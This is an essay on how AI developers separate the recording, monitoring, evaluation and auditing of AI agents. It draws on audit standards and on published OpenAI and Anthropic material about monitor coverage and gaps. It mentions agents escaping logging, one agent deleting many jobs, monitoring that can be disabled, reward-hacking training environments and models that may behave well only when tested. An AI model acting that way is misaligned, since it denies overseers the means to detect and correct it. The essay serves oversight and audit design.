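# Independence of monitoring and evaluation functions within AI development organisations

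## What do monitoring and evaluation teams do, and what would make one independent of the other?

Companies that build large AI models both monitor and evaluate them. Monitoring means continuously watching a model's inputs, outputs and actions during use, training or testing to spot whatever unwanted behaviour turns up. Evaluation is a planned assessment of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work, using tests set up to answer a particular question. Evaluators often draw on the records that monitoring produces, so the people who keep and filter those records have some influence over what the evaluators can conclude. Whether those people can also act as an independent check on the model is a new form of an old question, and most of the useful vocabulary for discussing it comes from accountancy and software engineering.

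The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes the two jobs in nearly the same way. Its 2025 *Federal Internal Control Standards* describe ongoing monitoring as a continual part of an agency's normal operations, and separate evaluations as periodic reviews that can show whether the ongoing monitoring works. GAO adds that separate evaluations are more objective when the reviewers have no responsibility for the activity under review. The standards are for government programmes, but AI developers should also have their monitoring evaluated.

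In AI development, evaluation also depends on monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for long stretches. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed certain failures, which staff noticed only during limited, monitored use inside the company. They paused access and built new evaluations from what they had seen. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If that is right, evaluators need records of actual use, however good their tests are.

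Monitoring also depends on where the model is running. When customers use it, the company may have promised to delete their conversations quickly or to keep staff from reading them. Fewer such promises limit the monitoring of employees' use, but there the model may have access to the company's own code and servers. Training produces so many practice runs that people can read only a small part of them. In testing, evaluators provoke misbehaviour on purpose, so an alert that would be worrying elsewhere may only mean that the test is working. A company can monitor one of these settings closely and another hardly at all. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it was working to strengthen its monitoring across all stages of training.

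### From the run to the evaluator

Suppose that an engineer at an AI company asks a model to speed up a slow database query and leaves it to work overnight. Partway through, the model comes across a password belonging to another team, uses it to look through that team's files, finds nothing helpful, and goes back to finish the job properly. In the morning the query is faster. (The case is invented, and companies may merge the steps below or take them in a different order.)

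An engineer chooses which machine to start a job on. If the logging system does not cover that machine, the job leaves no record, and an evaluator who reads the logs later will not see that it is missing.

If the system does capture the run, it stores a transcript, which is a record of one model run that includes inputs, outputs, use of tools such as a command line and, if the company keeps it, reasoning. The reasoning text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions is called its chain of thought. The engineers who build the logging system decide whether to save the chain of thought, and whether to save the full result of each command or only the first few lines. Depending on those decisions, the transcript of the overnight job could include the model's remark that the password is somebody else's, or it could only list the commands.

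A filter here means any rule that determines which records the company captures, flags, keeps, alters or shows to someone else. One common type redacts records, removing or masking part of them before another person sees them. Security staff have good reason to mask passwords in stored logs, but a reader can then see only that the model used a password, not whose it was. If the rule deletes the whole passage without marking the deletion, the reader can't tell that the model used a password at all.

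An automated monitor, often a second AI model, then reads the transcript and flags it if something seems to need review. The monitoring team decides how suspicious a run must look to be flagged, and may well choose that threshold based on how many flags the reviewers can check in a day. The monitor's recall is the share of all harmful or unwanted cases that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be harmful or unwanted. If 50 runs in a month involve misused passwords, and the monitor flags 100 runs, 40 of which are among those 50, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. The team can calculate precision by reading the flagged runs, but to calculate recall it also needs to know about the ten cases the monitor missed.

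The team also decides how much of a run the monitor considers at once. OpenAI found that checking single actions was not enough for long-running models, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence has a result nobody would have approved. For example, opening a configuration file, logging in and listing a directory are all ordinary actions for a coding model. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole session.

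People then review the flags and judge whether each is a real problem or a false alarm. In the system that OpenAI describes, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless interruptions, but it also gives the first decision to the person who wants the job finished. OpenAI does not describe who else, if anyone, reviews that decision.

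The company then stores or deletes what remains. It might keep flagged transcripts for a year and the rest for thirty days, on the advice of lawyers who want it to hold less personal data or engineers who want to reduce storage costs. Some months later, an evaluator might want to know how often the model uses passwords that nobody gave it. Someone else searches the stored transcripts and gives the evaluator the results.

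Some evaluations depend on usage records. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a system card (the document on safety and performance that a company publishes with a model), reports results on a set of conversations representative of challenging examples from production data, meaning data from real use. OpenAI discloses that it made the set difficult on purpose, so a reader can allow for it. The choices made in the overnight job are harder to allow for because the evaluator may never hear of them. Engineers can make all of these choices in good faith, and most are routine decisions that a competent engineer does not write down.

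Such choices can damage the completeness or integrity of records. A set of records is complete to the degree that it contains everything relevant that happened. GAO's accounting version is that all transactions and events have been properly recorded. A record has integrity if it has not changed since someone made it. If every transcript in the folder is exactly as the system first wrote it but an important one is missing, the folder has perfect integrity but is incomplete.

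### Separation of duties and self-review

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or team can both make an error or commit an abuse and hide it. Accountants have long used it to stop one person from controlling both an activity and the record of it. A clerk who can add suppliers to the company's list, approve their invoices, send the money and check the bank statement can invent a supplier, pay it, and mark the payment as correct. If one colleague approves the invoices and another checks the bank statement, the clerk would need an accomplice to commit this fraud. GAO asks managers to separate the responsibilities for authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the assets involved. It also acknowledges that employees can collude, and that an office may have too few people to divide the work, in which case managers need to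 design another control.

The principle also applies to computer systems. *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, in which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces the text of a US government security control, calls for security staff who administer access to a system not to administer its audit functions. An AI company could apply the same reasoning to transcripts. If one team decides what the logging system captures, sets the monitor's threshold, closes the flags and deletes the remaining transcripts, it can make a mistake at the first step and never see the evidence of it by the last. The concern here is less theft than honest error, which the team can miss as easily as it can keep others from seeing it.

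Dividing up the tasks does not solve a second problem, self-review, in which people assess work they are responsible for. The code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) treats self-review as a threat to an accountant's objectivity. IESBA (2025) gives the example of an accountant who carries out the feasibility study supporting the purchase of a business and then decides how the accounts should treat that purchase. Even an honest accountant who has concluded that the deal was sound is badly placed to notice signs that it wasn't. The code also covers self-review of technology that the accountant or their employer designed or developed. A monitoring team that assesses how well its own monitor works is in much the same position.

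Company structure can obscure whether two functions are independent. *Case Study 1*, a training case from the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA), describes a public accountant who is also the sole shareholder of a firm that keeps the books for about ten of his audit clients. He points out that the firm's staff prepare the records and send them directly to the clients for approval. But he owns the firm whose records he audits, and the question in the case is whether he is responsible for both the bookkeeping and the audit.

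IESBA asks auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. Outsiders cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind, so in practice they judge independence by the arrangements around the auditor.

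### Four kinds of independence

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on checking Space Shuttle software, distinguishes managerial, financial and technical independence. These correspond roughly to independence in reporting line, in money and career, and in method. AI monitoring also requires independence of information.

Independence of reporting line means that the checkers answer to someone outside the organisation that builds the system. According to the National Academies, they also choose which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use and when, and their findings have the most effect when they present them to the developers and management at the same time. A checker whose report goes first to the head of the team under review lacks this independence.

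A team that reports to someone outside the programme it checks may still depend on that programme for money. A safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but the programme's office provided part of the money for its checking. The National Academies counted it as managerially independent but financially dependent. Evaluators' personal interests can also threaten their independence. GAO's standards for government auditors warn of any "financial or other interest" that could improperly influence an auditor's judgement. An evaluator has such an interest if they hold shares in the company or hope for promotion from the executive whose product is late.

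Independence of method requires people who did not build the system, who form their own view of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they should test it separately so that a fault in the tool does not hide a fault in the system. NASA's software handbook reports that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had reviewed them. Evaluators of AI models lose some of this benefit if they read transcripts with the same automated monitor as the monitoring team, because it will probably miss the same problems again.

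Independence also has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further a checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. A team inside the company learns the system faster and costs less, but it also shares the developers' culture and feels the same peer pressure, which makes it prone to errors of omission.

Independence of information means that the checker can obtain evidence without the checked party selecting it. Financial auditors have long treated unrestricted access to a client's books as a condition of their work. The National Academies did not list access as a separate kind of independence, perhaps because software checkers at the time could read the code and run it again. Running an AI model again may not reproduce its past behaviour. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had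 misbehaved, it cautioned that the model might not repeat the same action, because of randomness and because the company could not reconstruct the environment perfectly. An evaluator can always run fresh tests to get evidence that no monitoring team has selected, but needs the original records to learn what a model did in the past.

This kind of independence is a matter of degree. An evaluator may receive a sample chosen by the monitoring team, set the criteria and have the team run the search, or search all the stored records without the team's help. Even an evaluator with full access can find only what the logging system recorded and nobody has deleted.

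An evaluation team can be independent in every other way and still depend on the monitoring team for its data. Suppose a company's board hires six evaluators who report to it directly. Their pay and budget are fixed for three years, none of them owns shares in the company, and they write their own tests and transcript-reading software. To find out how often the model uses passwords that nobody gave it, they ask the monitoring team for the last quarter's runs and receive 4,000 transcripts. To save them reading time, the monitoring team has left out every run that finished normally and drew no flag, including an overnight database job in which the model used such a password. The evaluators find three trivial cases and report to the board that the behaviour is rare. Nobody has pressured them and their methods are sound, but they can't tell from the transcripts they received that others are missing.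 A junior engineer on the monitoring team, with none of the evaluators' protections but with access to all the runs, could have found the overnight job in an afternoon.

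## How far can the team that keeps the records also check the model?

When a monitoring team tells its company's board that a model is behaving well, it is also vouching for the monitor that watched the model and for the records of what the model did. The team can judge some of these three things better than others, and it also matters whether the team is reporting good or bad news.

A report that the model misbehaved is easier to check than a report that it behaves well. If the team reports that a model used somebody else's password, the team can produce the transcript, and anyone with permission to read it can see whether the report is right. A report that the model almost never misuses passwords covers thousands of transcripts that nobody has read, so it is only as reliable as the monitor that sorted them and the logging system that captured them.

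To measure recall, the team has to find the cases the monitor missed. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 100 runs in a month and missed ten that involved misused passwords. If there were 20,000 runs that month, the ten missed cases are among 19,900 unflagged transcripts. A reviewer who reads 500 of these at random has a 78% chance of finding none of the ten, and would need to read more than 5,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

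Planting cases takes less work. Someone stages runs in which a model misuses a password, mixes them in with ordinary runs, and counts how many of the staged ones the monitor flags. This measures recall only for the kinds of misuse that person thought of. If the monitoring team writes the cases, it will probably write the ones it had in mind when it designed the monitor. The team can still run the test itself and get an informative result if an evaluator writes the cases and keeps them secret.

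The recording team is worst placed to judge whether its records are complete, because evidence of a missing record has to come from somewhere else. If the company's billing system shows 20,300 jobs and the transcript store holds 20,000 transcripts, then 300 jobs left no transcript. The recording team could make this comparison, but someone else should choose what to compare, because the team would probably use the systems it already knows about, and the missing jobs may have run on a machine it has forgotten.

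The team that keeps the records can credibly report misbehaviour it has found. It can also measure what share of misbehaviour its monitor catches if others write the test cases. But it should not be the only source for the claim that the records are complete, or for the claim that the model is safe, which depends on complete records.

### Arguments for and against combining the roles

The monitoring team can explain a transcript to a reviewer from another department without also deciding whether it shows a problem. This helps the reviewer because the team built the logging system and knows which strange transcripts are harmless. For example, a model that tries forty passwords in a minute may be attacking a server or running a test that an engineer wrote, and a reviewer working alone could spend days finding out which.

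Speed is another reason to combine the roles. If a model is copying files to an outside server, whoever is watching should stop it immediately, without first asking another department. An independent reviewer can still examine the incident later, along with cases in which the monitoring team decided not to act.

The argument about access is harder to answer, because transcripts can contain customers' private messages, working passwords and descriptions of security holes, and every additional reader could leak them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rank technical material such as logs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as the most sensitive that an auditor might need. They suggest that auditors read it in a clean room, a closed computing environment that logs everything they do and lets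 them examine files but not copy them out. This doesn't remove the risk, but if a company's engineers can already open the logs from their laptops, keeping out a few auditors does little to reduce it.

The main argument against combining the roles is that the team would be reviewing its own work. The monitoring team often knows its monitor's faults better than anyone and may be its harshest critic. A company should therefore ask the team for a list of known faults, though the list will leave out any the team hasn't noticed.

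Commercial pressure also affects what people notice. Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it, at least during training. They have strong incentives to release it quickly and might unintentionally downplay worrying results. A monitoring team may feel less of this pressure if nobody judges it by launch dates. However, each flag can hold up a release, and a team told to reduce the number of flags can do so by raising the threshold. Moving the review to another department won't help much if both departments answer to the executive who wants the release.

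Finally, a team that has never thought of some kind of misbehaviour will not log the evidence for it, design the monitor to catch it, or look for it in a review. A second team might do better, but it might also have the same training, work from the same definition of harm and use the same AI model to read the transcripts. How useful a second check is depends on how often it misses the same things as the first, and on which transcripts the second team can see.

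### Two checks in parallel and in series

Suppose that 100 transcripts in a large store show harmful behaviour, and that a monitor and a human reviewer would each miss 20% of them. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.)

If the monitor and the reviewer each read every stored transcript, they are working in parallel. The monitor misses 20 harmful transcripts. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, the reviewer misses 20% of those, so both miss only four. This assumes that an objection from either one is enough to flag a transcript. If the reviewer can overrule the monitor, the number missed rises back to 20.

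A reviewer who reads only the transcripts the monitor has flagged cannot catch the harmful ones it missed, and may wrongly dismiss some that it caught. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful transcripts and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 16 of those, 36 go undetected, compared with 20 for the monitor alone.

Working in series is useful because monitors raise false alarms. Suppose the store also holds 10,000 harmless transcripts and the monitor flags 1% of them. The reviewer then has 180 flags to read, 100 of them false. If the reviewer correctly dismisses 90 of the false ones, 74 flags remain, of which 64 are real, and precision rises from 44% to 86%. The reviewer also reads only 180 transcripts instead of 10,100. This is a sensible way to handle flags, but it can't reveal the monitor's misses. Reading a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts as well would catch only one or two more harmful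 cases on average, but it would show that the monitor was missing some.

The 4% figure also depends on the two sets of errors being independent, which is optimistic. The table shows how the figure changes if they are not independent but the monitor and the reviewer each still miss 20% overall.

| Share of the monitor's misses that the reviewer would also miss | Correlation between their errors | Undetected in parallel | Undetected in series |
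|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.25 | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 0 (independent) | 4% | 36% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer misses exactly what the monitor misses and adds nothing in either arrangement. Something close to this could happen if the reviewer relied on summaries written by the same AI model that did the monitoring. In the top row, the reviewer would catch everything the monitor misses, which is what a company hopes for when it hires people with different methods. But if those people see only flagged transcripts, 40% of the harmful cases go undetected, the worst result in the table, because they never see the cases the monitor missed and they wrongly dismiss some of the harmful cases it caught.

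Gaps in the records make both checks fail at once. If the logging system never captured ten of the 100 harmful runs, the share that goes undetected rises from 4% to 13.6%, even if the checks run in parallel and their errors on the recorded runs are independent.

### The Three Lines Model

A useful second checker can read what the monitor did not flag, tests whether the records are complete, and does not report to the managers who run the monitoring. Many large companies in other industries have an internal audit department with similar powers. It assesses the company's controls and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it assesses.

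The usual way to describe the team's place in a company is the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the IIA's 2020 version to AI companies. The first line provides the product and manages its risks. At an AI company, it includes the research leads and product managers. The second line supports the first with expertise on risk, and also monitors and challenges it. Both lines are part of management. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of the other two. External auditors and regulators are outside the company.

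A monitoring team could belong to the first or second line in this scheme. Watching and challenging engineers is second-line work, but a team that builds and runs a safety system the company relies on is also managing a risk directly, as the first line does. In either case the team is part of management, so the scheme makes internal audit responsible for telling the board whether the monitoring works.

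The model is popular, especially in finance. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the sample was small, and managers' perceptions of risk may not match the actual risk.

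Some of the criticisms Schuett collects apply closely to AI monitoring. Second-line teams can be too close to the people who make the profits, and may lack the skill to challenge them. They might also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This last problem is the same as that of checking in series, and a third line will not solve it if the auditors also work from the flagged cases. Several layers of checking can even make matters worse if each team assumes that another is doing the work.

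### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023) argues that developers of the most capable models need an internal audit function, meaning a permanent team with a fixed place in the company. People also use "internal audit" for any audit a company does on itself. In that looser sense, a safety team that tests its colleagues' work is doing internal audit, even if it reports to the head of research.

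His argument starts from the board's position. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most of its members work part-time and learn about the company from executives, who may say what they think the board wants to hear. Internal audit gives the board a second source. If the executive in charge of risk reports that the chance of a serious incident is low, the head of audit can say whether the method behind that estimate is sound. At an AI company, the monitoring team would report how many incidents it found, and the auditors would report how far the board can rely on that number.

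Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's own evaluations may mislead. The company may not have tested for some capability, or the results may not carry over from the laboratory to real use. Developers may interpret the results too favourably. A model could also behave well only because it has detected the test. He suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses its evaluations, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased readings of them. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves. He also wants auditors to check whether a company follows its safety framework, because a promise to pause development gives everyone involved a strong reason to conclude that a pause is unnecessary.

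Employees could also take concerns to the auditors. If an engineer believes that a manager is deleting inconvenient transcripts, complaining to that manager is risky and going to the press may expose sensitive information. An auditor who reports to the board can investigate without the information leaving the company. Schuett acknowledges that receiving such complaints is not a typical task for internal audit.

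When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett uses the episode to show how much damage a poorly informed board can do, but says it is hard to tell whether an internal audit team would have made any difference.

### How it could work in practice

Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions that Schuett left open. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly as models change and users find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap and last longer, but can fail to reflect what is happening on the servers. The paper's example is the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper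 in 2017 but left known security holes open until attackers used them.

Auditors of a company's monitoring would test whether the logs capture the interactions they should, whether the monitor produces alerts that people can act on, and whether staff can contain an incident under real conditions. Such an audit can show that the company would probably notice a certain kind of misuse, but not how often the model would attempt it. A board that wants to know whether a release is safe therefore also needs evaluations of the model.

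The auditors' conclusions depend on the evidence they can see. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends, written procedures show how a control should work, and interviews and incident reports show how people actually use it. Gomez and colleagues say auditors need technical access to the systems to verify that the logging is complete. Auditors who don't get it should say so and offer only limited assurance, the profession's term for a weaker conclusion based on less evidence. This rule would be very useful in AI monitoring, because a board learns much more from "we found no sign of missing transcripts, but could not examine the logging system" than from the first half of that sentence alone.

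A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can work within the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt their independence. If the company recruits auditors from its safety teams, they may also end up reviewing controls they helped to design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. An outside firm appears more independent and can start sooner, but more sensitive data has to leave the company, and the firm may also be trying to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced team in 2018 to a largely internal one by 2024.

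For monitoring, an internal head of audit with outside help seems the best of these options. An employee can look through the raw logs without a new contract for each request, and an outside specialist can supply a different method, which keeps the specialist's errors from overlapping with the employee's.

Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly audit the professional baseline for high-risk areas, but worry that findings will be out of date long before the next audit because models and staff change so fast. More frequent audits would take time from the engineers who keep the systems safe. Gomez and colleagues suggest quarterly audits only for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident, and short reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Automated tests could also check the logs continuously, but someone would have to audit the tests.

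Another problem with an annual audit of monitoring is that the evidence may no longer exist. If a company deletes unflagged transcripts after thirty days, an auditor who arrives in December can read only the last month's. The paper illustrates this kind of problem with an invented audit finding, in which a company's routine deletion destroyed key data before anyone could investigate an incident. The accompanying recommendation is to keep flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. That would help someone investigate an incident the monitor caught, but an auditor looking for what the monitor missed also needs unflagged sessions. Keeping a random sample of these would add a modest cost.

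### Support and objections

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023 about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 51 who replied, 44 (86%) agreed, 26 of them strongly, that these companies should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Three respondents disagreed.

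This support is weaker than it sounds. The survey covered 50 practices, and the average one drew 85% agreement, so internal audit was about as popular as the others. The researchers had invited 92 people they considered experts, and 25 of the respondents worked at the AI companies in question. Respondents did not have to give reasons, and the researchers suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. The description of internal audit that respondents endorsed was two sentences long and did not specify which logs the auditors could open.

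Perhaps the most serious objection is that management can capture the auditors. Schuett accepts that executives often find informal ways to influence internal audit, and that audit teams must work constantly to stay independent. Executives can also reorganise the teams under them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. An audit team is harder to break up quietly if only the board can hire, pay and dismiss its head. Schuett proposes adding external auditors, who have less to fear from the company's executives. They may still depend on internal staff to find the right records, so internal and external auditors work better together than alone.

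Schuett also expects friction, since researchers may find the auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would be good for society and sometimes for the company, because a rushed release can harm the company too. Auditing the monitoring should cause less delay than auditing the model, since Gomez and colleagues place most such work outside the critical path to a release. The demand on engineers' time is probably a bigger problem than the delay.

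Few people know both AI and internal audit. Schuett proposes training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. The shortage matters less for tasks that don't require knowing how a language model works. An experienced technology auditor can, for example, check who is able to delete transcripts, or compare a list of jobs with a list of logs. But judging whether a monitor has correctly interpreted a model's chain of thought takes a specialist.

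The security objection is the same as the earlier argument about sensitive access, and clean rooms answer much of it. Gomez and colleagues also propose sorting auditors into tiers, so that only technical staff see logs, and limiting how long auditors have access and how much they can request. OpenAI has already accepted such limits for an outside group, Apollo Research, which examined hidden reasoning from two of its models. But security can also be an excuse. If the head of security runs the monitoring and also decides what the auditors may read, the audited team is selecting the evidence, so the board should settle disputes about access.

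### Do AI companies have internal audit teams?

Schuett (2023, revised 2024) found no public sign that any developer of the most capable models had an internal audit function. In a 2022 article, he had noted that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, did seem to have one. But an audit team at a company of that size has many other things to examine, and it may never have examined an AI monitor.

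OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, an undated job posting that was online in July 2026, describes a new audit function that the company is building "from the ground up". The work includes assessing model governance, human oversight, system logs and security monitoring, which covers much of what an audit of AI monitoring would need. A second posting, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, is for more conventional work on accounts, payroll and regulatory compliance. OpenAI also has a separate governance, risk and compliance team, which *GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls* lists under Security. That team works with engineers to make the company's controls provable, so it looks more like a second line.

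The postings leave the new team's independence uncertain. OpenAI says the auditors will preserve their independence and that their reports will go to executives, regulators and the board. But it lists the jobs under Finance and does not say that the head of audit will answer directly to the board, which both Schuett and the survey treated as essential. The auditors will also advise the teams they audit, so someone who helps design a logging control this year could assess it next year. Both jobs come with equity, which gives the auditors a financial interest in the company's success. None of this is unusual for a technology company, and the board could deal with most of it through rules on reporting, pay and cooling-off periods. OpenAI does not say in the postings whether it has such rules, or whether the auditors will be able to read transcripts that the monitor did not flag.

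## How do AI companies divide recording, monitoring and evaluation?

Before an auditor can test a company's monitoring, somebody has to establish who does it. Companies have published little about this, especially for the AI agents their own staff use (models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision). *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published information about how they review these agents' work afterwards. If that is right, outsiders can't tell from public documents who reviews internal agents at Google DeepMind or Meta, or how.

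OpenAI has described a monitor that can pause a long session and a user who can let the work continue, but it has not said who else reviews that decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees releases. OpenAI said in September 2024 that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major models, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release. That is a strong formal power, but because the committee learns about the evaluations from executives, it has the same problem that Schuett saw in boards generally.

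Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough to answer most of the questions in the table.

| Question | Anthropic's published answer |
|---|---|
| Who captures the records? | Not disclosed in its safety policy or its August 2026 post on monitoring. It aims to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027. |
| Who may switch monitoring off? | Not disclosed in either document. Simple ways to do it exist, and Anthropic withholds the details. |
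| Who reviews flags? | AI control researchers, for a filtered selection of internal agents' runs. |
| Who runs evaluations? | Several internal teams, with some testing by outside organisations. |
| Who decides on release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy. The board must approve only in one special case. |
| Who can take a finding to the board? | Any employee can report a breach of the policy, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports. |

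### Monitoring agents inside Anthropic

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of one of these reports, lists how much internal traffic the company's monitors were reading in mid-July 2026. The monitors are two Claude models. Opus 4.6 reads only what the agent wrote, while Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt the agent was responding to.

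| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, inconsistently |

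The 25% rate understates how much of a coding agent's work the monitor covers. Roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the Opus 4.8 monitor at some point, probably because each step's prompt repeats many earlier steps. The 0.2% rate leaves much larger gaps. If an agent makes 100 calls in a session and the system samples each one independently at that rate, the monitor has only an 18% chance of receiving any of them. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

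A second filter then removes likely false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers. The reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to prevent a model from doing damage even if its training has given it harmful aims. They are well qualified to recognise sabotage by a model, but if they also built the monitor, they may miss the same things it misses. The number of runs they review might also be limited by how many they have time to read. To judge whether 50 is enough, outsiders would need to know how many runs the second filter discards.

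Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, which it describes only in the unredacted report. Keeping the methods secret is reasonable. Naming the people who have permission to use them would reveal much less than describing the methods, and would let outsiders see whether the engineers who run an agent can also exempt it from review. One employee's agents ran outside both the logging and the offline monitoring, and Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

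A single setting can control both a safeguard and its log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that automated filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, ending in April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Separation of duties usually applies to people, but it is just as useful for settings. If the log keeps running when a safeguard is turned off, someone who reads the log can notice that the safeguard has stopped.

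*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post Anthropic published on 31 August, announced that the company had since expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its most advanced agents. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Employees who want an exemption presumably have to request one, but Anthropic does not say in the post who decides.

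### Measuring the quality of offline review

In offline review, the monitor and the human reviewers read transcripts only after the agent has acted. They can't stop an action, but they can help the company limit the damage and fix the cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how well their monitors work by testing them on transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. GovAI calls these planted cases synthetic attacks.

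GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring from the companies' published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. The monitor could still miss most subtle cases, because employees may notice only the obvious ones.

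GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the fraction of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since otherwise the middle two figures mean little.

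A single figure can mislead, because a company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of attacks even if the company as a whole catches far fewer. In an invented example, a company monitors half of its agents' sessions. Its monitor flags 90% of the synthetic attacks it checks, but a second filter discards a third of those it flags, so 60% of the attacks reach a reviewer. Reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. If real attacks are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored sessions, the company would catch 24% of them (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8).

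Reviewers who know that a transcript is staged will probably read it more closely, so to test them, somebody outside the review team would have to add staged cases to the ordinary queue and keep a list of them. GovAI's first figure, the fraction of outputs that a company monitors, is hard to calculate for a different reason. The company must know how many outputs there were, and a session that left no record is missing from both the monitored count and the total.

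Realistic attacks are probably the hardest item on GovAI's list, and outsiders can help with them. A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. They found several new ones, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Finding several in such a short time suggests that the company's own tests had missed a fair number.

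### Who may dismiss a flag

Anthropic's August post is unusually frank about what can happen after a monitor flags something. It describes automated monitors that look for faults in reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which models practise during training. These faults let a model score well by cheating. Anthropic looks for them because it has found that they contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour later.

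By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing training environments faster than the review system could vet them, partly because a person had to decide whether the fault in each flagged environment was real. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for its production models for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them. The environments' owners did the testing and repairs, and each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new certification before the company could train on it again. This division of work is sensible if the owners do not also certify the environments, but Anthropic does not specify in the post who does.

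Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training too long. This is a risk whenever checks run in series. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects its reviewers to work more closely with environment owners to make the system more precise. The owners know their environments well, but they have a reason to want them back in use. A second reviewer could reread a random sample of the dismissed flags to check whether the first reviewers were too lenient.

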